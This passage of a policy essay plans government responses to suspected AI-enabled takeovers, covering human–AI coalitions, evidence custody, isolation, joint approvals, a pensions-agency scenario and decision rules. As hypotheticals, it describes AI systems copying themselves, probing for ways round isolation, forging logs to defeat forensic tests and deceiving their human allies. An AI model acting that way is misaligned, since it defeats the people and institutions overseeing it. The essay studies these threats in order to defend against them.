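In the last case, responders would have to protect whatever the coalition was attacking, because anyone could quickly assemble another coalition. Responders might also be able to work faster. If they needed only 4 days instead of 10, arrests alone would be enough even in the original example.

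The side that does most of the work isn't necessarily the hardest to replace. A minister may only sign papers, but the AI can't easily recruit another minister. The AI may write thousands of documents a day, but if a rival company sells a model that is nearly as good, the minister can replace it within days. Responders won't know exactly how long each replacement would take, but they can find out how many people hold the authority the plot needs, who has copies of the model, and whether another model could do the job.

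### What happens when armed groups lose their leaders

Researchers disagree about how well it works for a government to remove one part of a hostile organisation, its leadership. A 2009 study by the political scientist Jenna Jordan covered 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which governments targeted leaders of terrorist groups, including some just below the top. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, and only 17% of cases met that standard. Older, larger and religious groups were the most resilient. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) adds that 70% of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed anyway, a higher rate than among groups whose leaders were targeted.

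The 17% is a share of cases and the 70% is a share of groups, so they aren't directly comparable. A group that survived four attacks on its leaders and collapsed after the fifth would presumably count as four failures and one success in the 17% figure. Governments may also target the leaders of the toughest groups, which would have lasted longer anyway.

Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders with failed ones, since success often depends on luck. In 1916, for example, the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa reportedly drank at least half a cup of poisoned coffee during an American expedition against him and was only slightly ill.

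Johnston found 118 attempts to remove a top leader in a sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, and 46 of the attempts succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since only about 9% of campaigns ended in an average year. He found little evidence that failed attempts made things worse.

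Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objected that Johnston had included only top leaders, whose loss may matter most, and had left out many later operations that didn't destroy the groups they targeted. She also wanted a comparison with groups that had never lost a leader. Johnston had partly done this by comparing years with an attempt to similar years without one. The estimated benefits of success were still 28 or 29 points, but he considered this comparison more speculative than the rest of his analysis.

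In the same review, Jordan summarised Bryan Price's study of 207 terrorist groups. Groups that lost their top leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end than those that didn't. However, only 30% of the groups that lost their leader ended within two years, and the loss made little difference to groups more than 20 years old.

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different groups. Johnston included insurgents whether or not they attacked civilians, while most terrorism datasets include only groups that do. Terrorist groups and insurgencies are hard to tell apart, and according to *No Silver Bullets*, the features that make a terrorist group resilient also make it more like an insurgency.

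Johnston and Jordan differ less in their practical conclusions than in their statistics. Johnston thinks removing leaders works better as part of a wider campaign than on its own. In a later book, reviewed by NDU Press (2023), Jordan accepts that removing leaders sometimes works but expects it to have little effect on organisations such as Hamas, whose leadership had survived 81 attempts to target it.

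This research is only a loose guide to human–AI coalitions. If a minister and four aides began plotting last year, their group would be small and young, which would make it vulnerable according to Jordan's data. But she suggests that older groups survive partly because they have offices, hierarchies and a clear succession process. An AI could provide some of this from the start, for instance by keeping the minister's plans and briefing his replacement within an hour.

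None of these groups had a member that someone could copy. Johnston and Price also measured results over years, while a takeover might be complete in weeks. Responders therefore can't use the percentages to predict whether arresting a plotter will work. Price found no statistically clear difference between capturing a leader and killing one, which is mildly encouraging for governments that want to stay within the law. No comparable research exists on removing the AI from a coalition.

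### Acting on both sides at once

Responders who act against both the people and the AI need to consider the order. In the original example, if they shut the AI down on a Monday, they have until Wednesday to arrest the people who could restore it. If they make the arrests on Monday instead, they have until Saturday to shut the AI down. This suggests that they should arrest the people first.

If responders stop only the people or only the AI, the side that is left will look for replacements and also try to protect itself. An AI that learned of the arrests could copy itself to other machines within an hour, and aides who noticed that the AI had been shut down could destroy papers and leave the country. To prevent both, police and engineers would probably have to act within minutes of each other.

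Acting against both the people and the AI requires more proof because responders need evidence against each. Engineers may be able to pause a model on suspicion, but police need probable cause for an arrest. Suppose officials are 80% sure that a minister is involved and 80% sure that his AI has aims of its own. If these judgments are independent, there is a 64% chance that both are right. The two judgments would probably share some evidence, so the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If gathering the evidence for the arrests takes two weeks, the coalition has two more weeks to advance the takeover.

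Preparing both halves of the operation also means telling more people, including engineers, police officers, a judge and whoever runs the data centre. If each person has an independent 2% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak is 33% with 20 people and 55% with 40. An AI with access to official email could learn of the plan even if nobody leaks it, so responders should prepare on paper or on machines that the suspected AI has never been able to reach. If the plan leaks, the plotters may act early, which could be worse than if responders had removed only one side.

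### Cutting the channel between people and AI

Responders may be able to cut the people and the AI systems off from each other before they have enough proof to remove either. A cloud provider could suspend the accounts that the minister's office uses to instruct its AI. If an AI is hiring people through RentAHuman, the site, which holds the money for jobs in escrow, could block the AI's payments.

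Research on armed groups offers some support for this approach. A contributor to War on the Rocks writes that most of the evidence favours disrupting supply lines, logistics and outside support, with removing leaders as one tactic among several. The comparison is loose because a smuggling route is usually harder to replace than an online account.

Cutting the channel has less effect if the two sides no longer need to communicate. An obedient AI may have enough orders to last a month, and an AI with its own aims may not need orders. The minister could also open an account with another supplier. Cutting the channel warns both sides that someone is investigating them, so responders should be ready to follow it quickly with arrests and a shutdown.

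### Offering leniency to people who disclose

An aide may know things that investigators would take months to discover, such as where the backups are and which officials have joined the plot. A prosecutor could offer that aide a shorter sentence, or none, in return for the information. Johnston notes that members of armed groups sometimes secretly help governments find the groups' leaders.

Italy used such cooperation against the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group that kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978. In February 1980, police arrested Patrizio Peci, who led the group in Turin, and his information led to dozens more arrests. A law passed in 1982 offered reduced sentences to members who cooperated. According to Johnston, intelligence from captured leaders helped the authorities dismantle the rest of the group. The Red Brigades kidnapped and murdered Peci's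 brother Roberto in 1981, so responders who offer leniency may also have to protect the informer's family.

Competition authorities use leniency to make members of a price-fixing cartel distrust one another. Under the American programme, only the first company to report a cartel can qualify, so every member has to worry that another will confess first. A government could make the same offer to the first official who disclosed a takeover.

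Leniency is most likely to attract people who doubt that the plot will succeed. Suppose an aide expects 15 years in prison if the plot fails but would get only 2 for disclosing it now. If he thinks it has a 40% chance of failing, his expected sentence for keeping quiet is 6 years. He might still keep quiet if he expects a successful plot to make him a minister.

People who wrongly believe they control the AI might change sides once they see proof that it has been deceiving them. But they might ask the AI whether the proof is genuine, which would give it a chance to deceive them again. Someone an AI hired to deliver a parcel has probably committed no crime, so he may not need leniency, but he does need to know whom to call.

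Leniency lets some guilty people escape punishment. It also gives informers a reason to exaggerate or to accuse someone else, perhaps a person the AI has framed. Responders can reduce the risk of false information by rewarding only information they can check, such as the location of a server.

Some researchers would offer deals to AI systems too. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal to offer a misaligned model money or computing power for turning itself in, and reports Will MacAskill's view that such a model might prefer a deal to a takeover attempt. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that deals with early misaligned systems could help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones built later. But researchers disagree about how coherent models' goals are, if they have any. In a crisis, responders would also struggle to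 show that they would keep their promise or to check that the AI had revealed every copy of itself.

### Whether it matters which part is human

One view is that the distinction between people and AI matters little in a coalition, because agency belongs to the combined system. A takeover requires great technical ability, a plan and an understanding of how to gain power. If a person supplies the plan and the understanding, an AI that has only the technical ability can be as dangerous as one that has all three. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges without having any aims of its own. The people who built it chose the target and planned the attack.

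This is a good reason not to wait for proof that an AI has its own goals before treating a coalition as dangerous. But responders still need separate remedies for the people and the AI, since measures such as imprisonment work only on people.

Human involvement also gives responders opportunities they wouldn't have against an AI acting alone. A minister involved in the takeover can supervise only so many AI agents, so if he insists on approving every important step, he slows the takeover down. He also has to exchange messages with his AI, and investigators may be able to intercept them.

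## First measures that limit the damage whatever the cause

Responders can limit the damage from a takeover before they know whether people or AI systems are behind it, or whether anyone is. In RAND's exercise, participants looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense to them whoever had launched the attack. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted to isolate suspect data centres and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military command links. Participants were also unsure what side effects their emergency measures would have, so the term "no-regret" is a little optimistic.

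RAND's preparedness report of July 2025 explains why such measures need to be prepared in advance. Governments and developers have no common way to recognise a loss of control. They rely mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. The report recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment. But it is about AI systems that escape human oversight, so it gives developers much of the work. That would be a mistake if a developer's chief executive were behind the takeover. *AI-enabled coups* partly addresses this problem with safeguards against company and government leaders.

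The table lists holding measures in the order a responder would take them. Joint approval and end dates come last because they govern how responders use the other measures, but a government has to agree on both before a crisis.

| Holding measure | Misaligned AI | Human power grab | Structural loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move decisions and communications off suspect systems | Keeps the AI from reading or altering the responders' plans | Keeps out plotters who control official systems | Makes officials take some decisions themselves again |
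| Copy logs and models | Preserves records before the AI can edit them | Preserves orders that plotters would delete | Shows who dropped each human check, and when |
| Freeze new permissions, computing power and transfers of authority | Stops the AI from gaining access through official channels, but not by theft | Stops plotters from filling more posts | Pauses further delegation, but leaves existing dependence |
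| Isolate systems in stages | Slows copying and attacks on outsiders | Takes away the plotters' tools, if their own systems aren't exempt | Stops harmful interactions between systems, but interrupts services |
| Run essential services manually or separately | Lets responders cut off the AI without cutting off patients | Keeps services running without the plotters' AI | Shows how much the staff can still do |
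| Require approval from independent institutions | Forces the AI to deceive several institutions | Forces plotters to control several institutions | Makes an office justify further delegation to outsiders |
| Set end dates | Forces a check on whether the threat remains | Limits how long plotters can use emergency powers | Keeps a stopgap from replacing reform |

### Moving decisions and communications

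Responders first need a safe way to communicate. In one run of RAND's exercise, participants pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A small team could meet in person, use phones and laptops that have never connected to the suspect network, and confirm important orders by calling numbers on a printed list. The team should also avoid using AI to take minutes or summarise evidence until it has a system it can trust.

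The main drawback is delay, since ten people in a room can't easily consult 200 specialists. The disruption is worse without preparation. When Ireland's public health service switched off all its IT systems on 14 May 2021 to stop a ransomware attack, it immediately lost email and networked phones, and many doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper.

A plotter could use a private channel to exclude the opposition and avoid leaving an official record, so someone from another institution should join it and take notes. He could also block the move to a private channel by insisting that everyone use the official network for security reasons. Staff need to know beforehand whom they can contact outside their own chain of command. RAND recommends disclosure channels and legal protection for developers' employees, and officials would need both.

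### Putting evidence in safe hands

Responders should first switch off automatic deletion, which takes minutes, and then copy the logs, the training records and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They should also copy records held by outsiders, such as the cloud provider and the phone company, because a suspect is less likely to have altered those. If a model has one trillion weights stored at two bytes each, they fill 2 terabytes, and copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second can take about 27 minutes.

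Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and saving the fingerprint in several safe places. It is a short code calculated from all the model's weights, so changing even one weight produces a different code. If the running model's fingerprint no longer matches the saved one, someone or something has changed the model. A match doesn't show that the model is safe, though, because a secret loyalty installed during training would already be in the original.

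No single custodian should be able to destroy or hide the evidence. Responders could store encrypted copies in two places, such as a court and an audit office, and divide the key among three institutions so that any two can decrypt them. One dishonest institution could not then read the files alone or stop the other two from reading them.

Custodians should keep all copies of the models and logs offline, because a thief could run a stolen model and the logs may contain medical records or trade secrets. Developers may resist keeping detailed logs. Davidson and colleagues note that a court could demand a company's logs and use them against it, which gives the company a reason to record less. A law could require developers to keep the records and limit what investigators may use them for. Governments would also need technical help. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to capture and study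 versions of the rogue model, but thought this might require a partnership with AI companies.

### Freezing new permissions, computing power and authority

A freeze stops the situation from getting worse while leaving existing permissions in place. Administrators grant no new access to AI systems, cloud providers refuse requests for extra capacity, and officials can't hand their powers to an AI system or to a new appointee.

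China did something similar in early 2026, after an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. A national cybersecurity body had warned that the agent could misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important data. The regulators were worried about data security, not a takeover, but they limited access before any catastrophe occurred.

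A freeze on authority must not stop elections or keep anyone in office past the end of their term. Otherwise, a defence minister who expects to lose an election would have a reason to ask for a freeze. The freeze also needs exceptions for urgent work, since an engineer may need new access to fix a security flaw. Two people from different institutions could approve each exception and record the reason.

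Responders can freeze what is new only if they know what was there before. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't set priorities during the crisis. An agency should therefore keep a current list of its AI permissions, normal computing use and authorised decision-makers, with a copy outside the agency.

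### Isolating systems without deleting them

Engineers can isolate an agent in stages, without deleting anything. They might first block its access to the internet and to other agents, then revoke its access to payments, then pause it and save its working memory, and disconnect the whole data centre last. Google took a very limited step of this kind in February 2024, when it temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people because of inappropriate content. It could leave the rest of the service running.

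Participants in every run of RAND's exercise wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which those were. Some thought manufacturers would have to build physical switches into robots and vehicles, because an attacker could compromise a switch that depended on software. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar safeguard for power plants and grids. People would keep a physical means of shutting them down that no one could bypass over a network, and restarting them would require two people to prove their identity in person.

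Isolation does more harm as it extends to more systems. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains, though he has no comparable event to base this on. Some owners will object even to a small step. In the European exercises, criminals were exploiting a model from a fictional developer that the government had funded, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. When a similar open-weight model appeared in the second turn, governments also lost the leverage they had over the first developer. Responders can isolate only the machines they can identify and reach, and a model that anyone can download may be running on thousands of others.

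The order should cover every system with the same permissions, including those of the person who signs it, so that a plotter can't exempt himself. Some citizens may also try to help by smashing robots. Participants in RAND's exercise feared this could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis, and it would also destroy evidence.

### Running essential services without the suspect AI

Manual operation works well if the people and equipment for it still exist. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Restoring power on a more automated grid with fewer engineers might have taken much longer.

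Other services can use a separate system, such as an older program or another supplier's model on its own network. A pensions agency could pay each person what it paid them last month and correct the errors later. Participants in every run of RAND's exercise wanted such backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food and health care.

Working by hand also leaves a backlog. Suppose a hospital laboratory processes 1,000 tests a day with AI and 300 without it. After three days without AI, it has 2,100 tests waiting. If it can then process 1,200 a day while 1,000 new ones arrive, it needs ten and a half days to catch up. Doctors should therefore agree in advance which tests come first.

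Managers may try to block the switch by saying that their staff can't cope, and under a structural loss of control they may be right. A plotter could also use the emergency to bring in loyal temporary workers. Regular drills, perhaps one day every three months, would show which managers are telling the truth. Drills would also make leaders more willing to order isolation, since Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to take drastic steps if they know the harm will be manageable.

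### Requiring approval from independent institutions

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that orders to military AI either pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto the orders. The same approach suits emergency measures, provided the institutions approving them don't answer to one another. Approvals from two deputies of the same minister amount to one, because the minister can dismiss both.

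How many approvals to require depends on whether responders worry more that plotters will block a measure or that they will misuse it. Suppose there are three institutions, and plotters have an independent 10% chance of controlling each.

| Who must approve | Chance that plotters can block a needed measure | Chance that plotters can order a measure by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
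| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A sensible plan would let any one institution start a reversible measure for 24 hours, require two to extend it, and require all three for anything hard to undo, such as deleting a model. The figures in the table depend heavily on the institutions being independent of each other. If one president chose all three heads, and controlling him meant controlling them all, every figure would be 10%.

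The institutions also need separate sources of advice. Shamir and colleagues found that governments couldn't confidently assess the risk when they had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. If a judge, a legislator and a regulator all approve a measure after the same company briefing, their approvals are not independent. Each institution should have its own technical adviser and someone on duty at night, with a named substitute.

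Joint approval takes time, and some officials will want to skip it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, about the development of advanced AI, in which some participants thought that whoever built it first would gain an advantage. These participants favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal process. If one institution can start a short measure alone, officials have less reason to bypass that process.

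### Giving every emergency power an end date

An emergency measure should lapse automatically unless someone other than the person using it votes to renew it. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

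South Africa's constitution has a stronger rule, under which a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A majority of members can extend it the first time, for up to three months, but each later extension needs 60%. A government with a narrow majority would therefore need support from other parties to keep its emergency powers after the first extension.

End dates also have a drawback, because an opponent can wait for a date it knows. Officials should therefore be able to renew a measure before it lapses. The plan should fix the time of the vote and name a backup location, so that plotters can't prevent the vote by cancelling a meeting. Only powers and restrictions should expire. The copied evidence should stay in custody, because otherwise plotters would only have to delay the investigation until someone destroyed it.

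### What governments and companies have adopted

By December 2026, governments and companies had adopted parts of these measures, but no known plan combined them. Incident reporting has advanced furthest. According to Zhang and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. China's guidelines for generative AI services recommend automated real-time monitoring.

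Isolation depends mostly on the existing legal powers described earlier and on companies' own procedures. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one such holding measure, but companies can change these rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

Approval from independent institutions is still mainly a proposal. The AI Kill Switch Act would require consultation only among officials who work for the president, so it would offer little protection against him. California's proposal to let developers challenge an order in court is better, but neither proposal had become law by the end of November. Having several custodians hold fingerprints is also still a proposal, and no known law requires government offices to practise working without their AI.

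The federal plans are vague as well. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left questions about implementation and authority unanswered. Politicians are paying some attention, though. Stix and colleagues count SB 53 and a proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act among recent legal frameworks relevant to loss of control. Chatham House suggests extending protocols that international bodies can activate without waiting for governments to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board could adapt its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

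### The first 72 hours at a pensions agency

Suppose the auditor who found unexplained computing costs, new permissions, bypassed officials and altered logs works at a pensions agency with 400 AI agents. The agency is due to pay one million pensions on Wednesday morning. The country's plan involves the national audit office, a duty judge and a parliamentary committee on which the opposition holds half the seats. Any one of them can start a measure for 24 hours, any two can extend it to the end of the third day, and only parliament can extend it further.

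Officials need an agreed trigger for these measures, because participants in the European exercises spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The plan starts at level 4 of the five warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Signs of level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment. The scale describes AI behavior, but a person may have altered these logs, so the audit office uses it only to decide when to act, not to identify the cause.

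| Time | Measure | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 (hour 0) | The response team moves to a separate room and clean phones | Audit office | Hour 24, unless renewed |
| 09:00 (hour 1) | The agency and its cloud provider stop deleting records and copy the logs and models | Audit office | The order ends at hour 25, unless renewed. The copies stay in custody |
| 10:00 (hour 2) | The agency grants no new AI permissions, buys no extra computing power and makes no appointments | Audit office | Hour 26, unless renewed |
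| 14:00 (hour 6) | Engineers cut the agents off from the internet and from one another | Duty judge | Hour 30, unless renewed |
| Tuesday 04:00 (hour 20) | Some agents look for ways round the block, so engineers pause those that can approve payments | Duty judge | Hour 44, unless renewed |
| 08:00 (hour 24) | The institutions review all the measures and renew them | Audit office and judge | Hour 72 |
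| 12:00 (hour 28) | Staff prepare to pay pensions from last month's list | Committee | Hour 52, after Wednesday's payment |
| Wednesday 14:00 (hour 54) | The provider's records show that two departments bought the unexplained computing power, so that part of the freeze ends early | Audit office and committee | Immediately |
| 20:00 (hour 60) | Parliament renews the isolation and the freeze on permissions, but lets the agency make appointments again | Majority of parliament | Seven days after hour 72 |

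On Tuesday the minister asks to exempt 12 agents that serve his office. The judge and the committee offer to let independent experts inspect the agents, but he refuses. He may be protecting confidential work or hiding something, so the 12 agents stay under the same restrictions as the others.

Paying from last month's list will also cause some errors. If 5,000 of the million pensioners have died, joined or changed their entitlement since then, 0.5% of the payments will be wrong. At an average of $1,500 each, the agency would overpay by at most about $7.5 million, even if every wrong payment should have been zero, and it can recover some of that. Not paying at all could leave a million people without money for food and rent.

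By Thursday morning the responders still don't know the cause. The agents tried to get round a restriction, the minister refused an inspection, and two departments bought computing power without telling each other, and each fact points towards a different explanation. But the pensioners have their money, and the responders still have the evidence, whether they continue the investigation or commit to a remedy.

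### When an AI moves faster than the plan

A capable AI might spread before a committee can meet. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Suppose a system starts with one copy and doubles the number every six hours. If engineers cut its internet access at hour 6, they would have 2 copies to deal with, rather than 16 after a day or 4,096 after three. But if the copying started a week before the auditor noticed, cutting access six hours after that would be far too late.

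Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a newly escaped system still depends on machines that people can identify. A careful, staged response makes sense during that period only if each stage takes minutes. If responders see copies appearing outside the agency, they should skip the early stages and disconnect every machine they can reach, then review the order within hours.

Some measures work even if the AI acts faster than people can. Clean phones, offline evidence and manual services remain useful after it has spread. Machines can also be designed to stop by default. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic permission from systems that people control, and that the robots' hardware should enforce this. If the permission lasted 24 hours, a robot would stop within a day of people refusing to renew it. To keep the robots running, the AI would have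 to steal or forge the permission. Whoever issued the permission would also have great power, so approval should again come from more than one institution.

### When plotters hold one of the approvals

If the plotters control the duty judge, he can start a 24-hour measure against the opposition or refuse to approve one against his allies. He can't extend his own order unless another institution agrees, and if he refuses to act, the audit office or the committee still can. The plan should also stop him from reissuing the order the next day on the same evidence. If every institution had to agree, plotters who controlled only one could block any measure, so responders should reserve that rule for steps that would do more harm if misused than if delayed.

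If the plotters control one of the three institutions, the divided evidence remains usable because the other two custodians can open it. The freeze also stays in force, provided the plotters can't approve exceptions alone. Neither measure is much use if they control two of the institutions. The response would then depend on people outside the plan, such as cloud providers, journalists and foreign governments.

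A powerful leader could abolish the plan before starting a takeover. Davidson and colleagues accept that someone seizing power might remove many safeguards, but argue that some would be hard for that person to remove alone. For instance, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI developer without the developer's consent. The argument is weaker in a country where the government can threaten the developer, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

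### When temporary measures become permanent

Honest officials may have good reasons to keep an emergency measure. Gruetzemacher notes that the one sure way to neutralise a contained AI is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, so lifting it may never feel completely safe. People who gained power under the measure will have less honest reasons to keep it, and these can be hard to tell apart from the good ones.

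An end date still works despite this objection if each renewal is harder to get than the last and the people using the power don't control the vote. Evidence custody and manual drills can safely continue for years, because neither gives one person much power over others. The freeze on appointments is more dangerous because, if it lasted a year, it would protect whoever was already in office, including any plotters. It should be among the first measures to end. Long isolation needs similar care, since a government that keeps other people's AI offline has an advantage even if it began with good intentions.

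### When the trend is slow

A 72-hour freeze does almost nothing about a structural loss of control that developed over years. A hospital that stops adding AI permissions on Monday still depends on the ones it already granted on Thursday, and it may approve more than usual the following week to clear the backlog.

This objection therefore defeats the case for the freeze and the isolation, except where AI systems are interacting dangerously at that moment, but not the case for manual drills. If a drill shows that a claims office that handles 1,000 cases a day can handle only 150 without AI, its managers and the public have a figure they can track, and the staff have had some practice. Copied records also help, because they can show, for example, that officials overruled the AI in 8% of cases three years ago and in almost none now.

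Putting end dates on ordinary AI permissions could also work against a slow trend. An office that let AI settle tax disputes would have to reapply each year to someone outside the office and show that its staff could still check the results. Many offices would probably get their renewals, and some would treat the application as a formality, but they would have to apply while they still had people who knew how to do the work.

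## When to commit to a remedy for one cause

Holding measures gave the responders at the pensions agency some time, but won't remove a misaligned AI or a plotter, or train staff to work without AI. Eventually the responders have to choose between shutting down the AI systems, acting against people, reforming the agency and holding for longer. When to commit depends on how likely each cause is and how much damage each mistake would do.

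Suppose, using invented figures, that they score the damage from 0 (none) to 100 (a complete and permanent takeover). They think there is a 50% chance that the cause is misaligned AI, 30% that it is a human power grab and 20% that it is a structural loss of control. For simplicity, they leave out mixtures of causes. The holding row shows the damage if they keep their holding measures in place and never learn the cause.

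| Response | Loss if misaligned AI | Loss if human power grab | Loss if structural | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down AI systems | 20 | 70 | 60 | 43 | 55 |
| Acting against people | 80 | 15 | 55 | 55.5 | 60 |
| Reform | 90 | 75 | 25 | 72.5 | 70 |
| Holding | 40 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 25 |

### Expected loss

The expected loss of a response is its average loss across the possible causes, weighted by their probabilities. For a shutdown, that is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 43. Holding has the lowest expected loss, at 41. Misaligned AI is the most likely cause, but a shutdown does so much damage in the other half of cases that holding is slightly better.

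More evidence could make a shutdown the better choice. If the probability of misaligned AI is p, and a power grab remains one and a half times as likely as a structural cause, the expected loss is 66 − 46p for a shutdown and 42 − 2p for holding. These are equal when p is 24/44, so a shutdown has the lower expected loss when p is above about 55%.

If the other two causes keep their relative odds in each case, acting against people beats holding once the chance of a power grab exceeds about 56%, and reform beats holding once the chance of a structural cause exceeds about 69%. Reform needs the most certainty because it does so badly against the other causes. Passing its threshold does not make a remedy legal.

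The main argument for using expected loss comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In 1954 he showed that anyone whose choices meet certain reasonable conditions must act as if they assigned a probability to each possibility and chose the option with the best average result (summarised in Anderson and Zachary, 2022, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*).

But Savage's theorem doesn't supply the probabilities, and critics object that nobody knows them in cases like this. There is no record of how often each cause leads to a takeover. One adviser might put the chance of misaligned AI at 50% and another at 60%, and neither could prove the other wrong. In this example, whether the agency loses its AI systems depends on which estimate it uses.

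Responders who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a range. Anderson and Zachary describe a method in which planners find each option's worst average result across the probabilities they consider possible, then choose the option whose worst result is best. If the advisers agree only that the chance of misaligned AI is between 40% and 70%, the worst results are 47.6 for a shutdown and 41.2 for holding (lower is better), so they should hold. If they agree on 60% to 80%, the figures are 38.4 and 40.8, so they should shut the systems down. In practice, they would commit once even the most doubtful adviser's estimate was above the threshold.

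### Minimax regret

Regret is the loss from a chosen response minus the loss from the best response to the true cause. If the responders shut down the AI systems and a person turns out to be behind the takeover, they lose 70 when they could have lost 15, so their regret is 55. Responders who follow minimax regret choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is holding, at 25.

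This rule doesn't require probabilities. Anderson and Zachary note that it also gives public bodies a clear procedure, which helps them avoid accusations of favouritism. Britain's National Grid has used the rule to help decide which projects to start on its electricity network. Officials who may have to act against their own minister would have good reason to want such a procedure.

A simpler rule would be to minimise the largest loss, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods in climate economics, describes this as often too conservative. Suppose there were a fourth cause under which every response lost between 98 and 99. People following the simpler rule would choose whichever response lost 98, even if it did much worse under the other three causes. Minimax regret avoids this problem because a one-point difference in loss produces a regret of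 only one. When Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, minimax regret gave an average loss about 4% lower.

The most serious objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each cause is. If the responders were 99% sure that misaligned AI was to blame, a shutdown would have an expected loss of about 20 and holding about 40. They would still hold under minimax regret, because of the 1% chance that they were wrong.

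The result can also depend on very few scenarios. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examines how Britain decides how much electricity capacity to buy and finds that two scenarios largely determine the answer, so planners need to choose those two with great care. In the takeover example, the largest regrets for both shutdown and holding come from the power grab column, so moderate changes to the structural column would not affect the choice between them.

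Responders can combine the two rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over probabilities within each model of the climate and economy, then uses minimax regret to choose a policy across the models. In a takeover, engineers might be able to estimate the odds that a shutdown would reach every copy of an AI, even if nobody could give odds for the cause. Responders could use those odds to calculate the loss in each cell of the table, then apply minimax regret across the columns.

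### How long to wait for better evidence

The value of information is how much it reduces the expected loss by letting people choose better. If the responders could learn the cause for certain, they would always use the right remedy. They would lose 20 points in half of cases, 15 in 30% and 25 in 20%, an average of 19.5. Without that knowledge, their lowest possible expected loss is 41, so perfect attribution is worth 21.5 points.

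If each day of delay adds 3 points of damage, it is worth waiting up to about seven days for perfect attribution, and less time for anything less reliable. Attribution took 123 days after the RubyGems alarm, which would be too long to wait at this rate of damage.

Real evidence is usually imperfect. Suppose a forensic test gives the result "AI" in 80% of cases where misaligned AI is the cause and in 20% of other cases. With the original probabilities, each result is equally likely. After an "AI" result, the chance that misaligned AI is the cause rises to 80%, and the best response is a shutdown, with an expected loss of 29.2. After a "not AI" result, a power grab becomes the most likely cause at 48%. The best response is then to act against people, with an expected loss of 40.8, though holding is almost as good at 41.6.

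The average of 29.2 and 40.8 is 35, so the test is worth 6 points. The responders should run the test if the result will take less than two days.

### When someone can forge the evidence

A misaligned AI might alter the logs that the test relies on, so that the test detects it in only 40% of cases instead of 80%. The test is still useful to responders who know this. An "AI" result now comes up only 30% of the time, but it still raises the chance of misaligned AI to 67%, enough to justify a shutdown. A "not AI" result gives them little information, so they should hold. Their expected loss is 39.4, which makes the test worth 1.6 points, or about half a day's delay.

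Responders who don't know about the forgery would use the test as before and act against people whenever the result was "not AI". Their expected loss would be 47, 6 points higher than if they had never run the test.

| How responders use the test | Expected loss if the evidence is genuine | Expected loss if an AI can forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and hold | 41 | 41 |
| Shut down after "AI", act against people after "not AI" | 35 | 47 |
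| Shut down after "AI", hold after "not AI" | 35.4 | 39.4 |

The cautious policy in the last row does 0.4 points worse if the evidence is genuine and 7.6 points better if an AI can forge it, so it is the better policy if there is more than a 5% chance that a misaligned AI could tamper with the test in this way. Responders should be especially reluctant to arrest people just because a test has failed to find a rogue AI.

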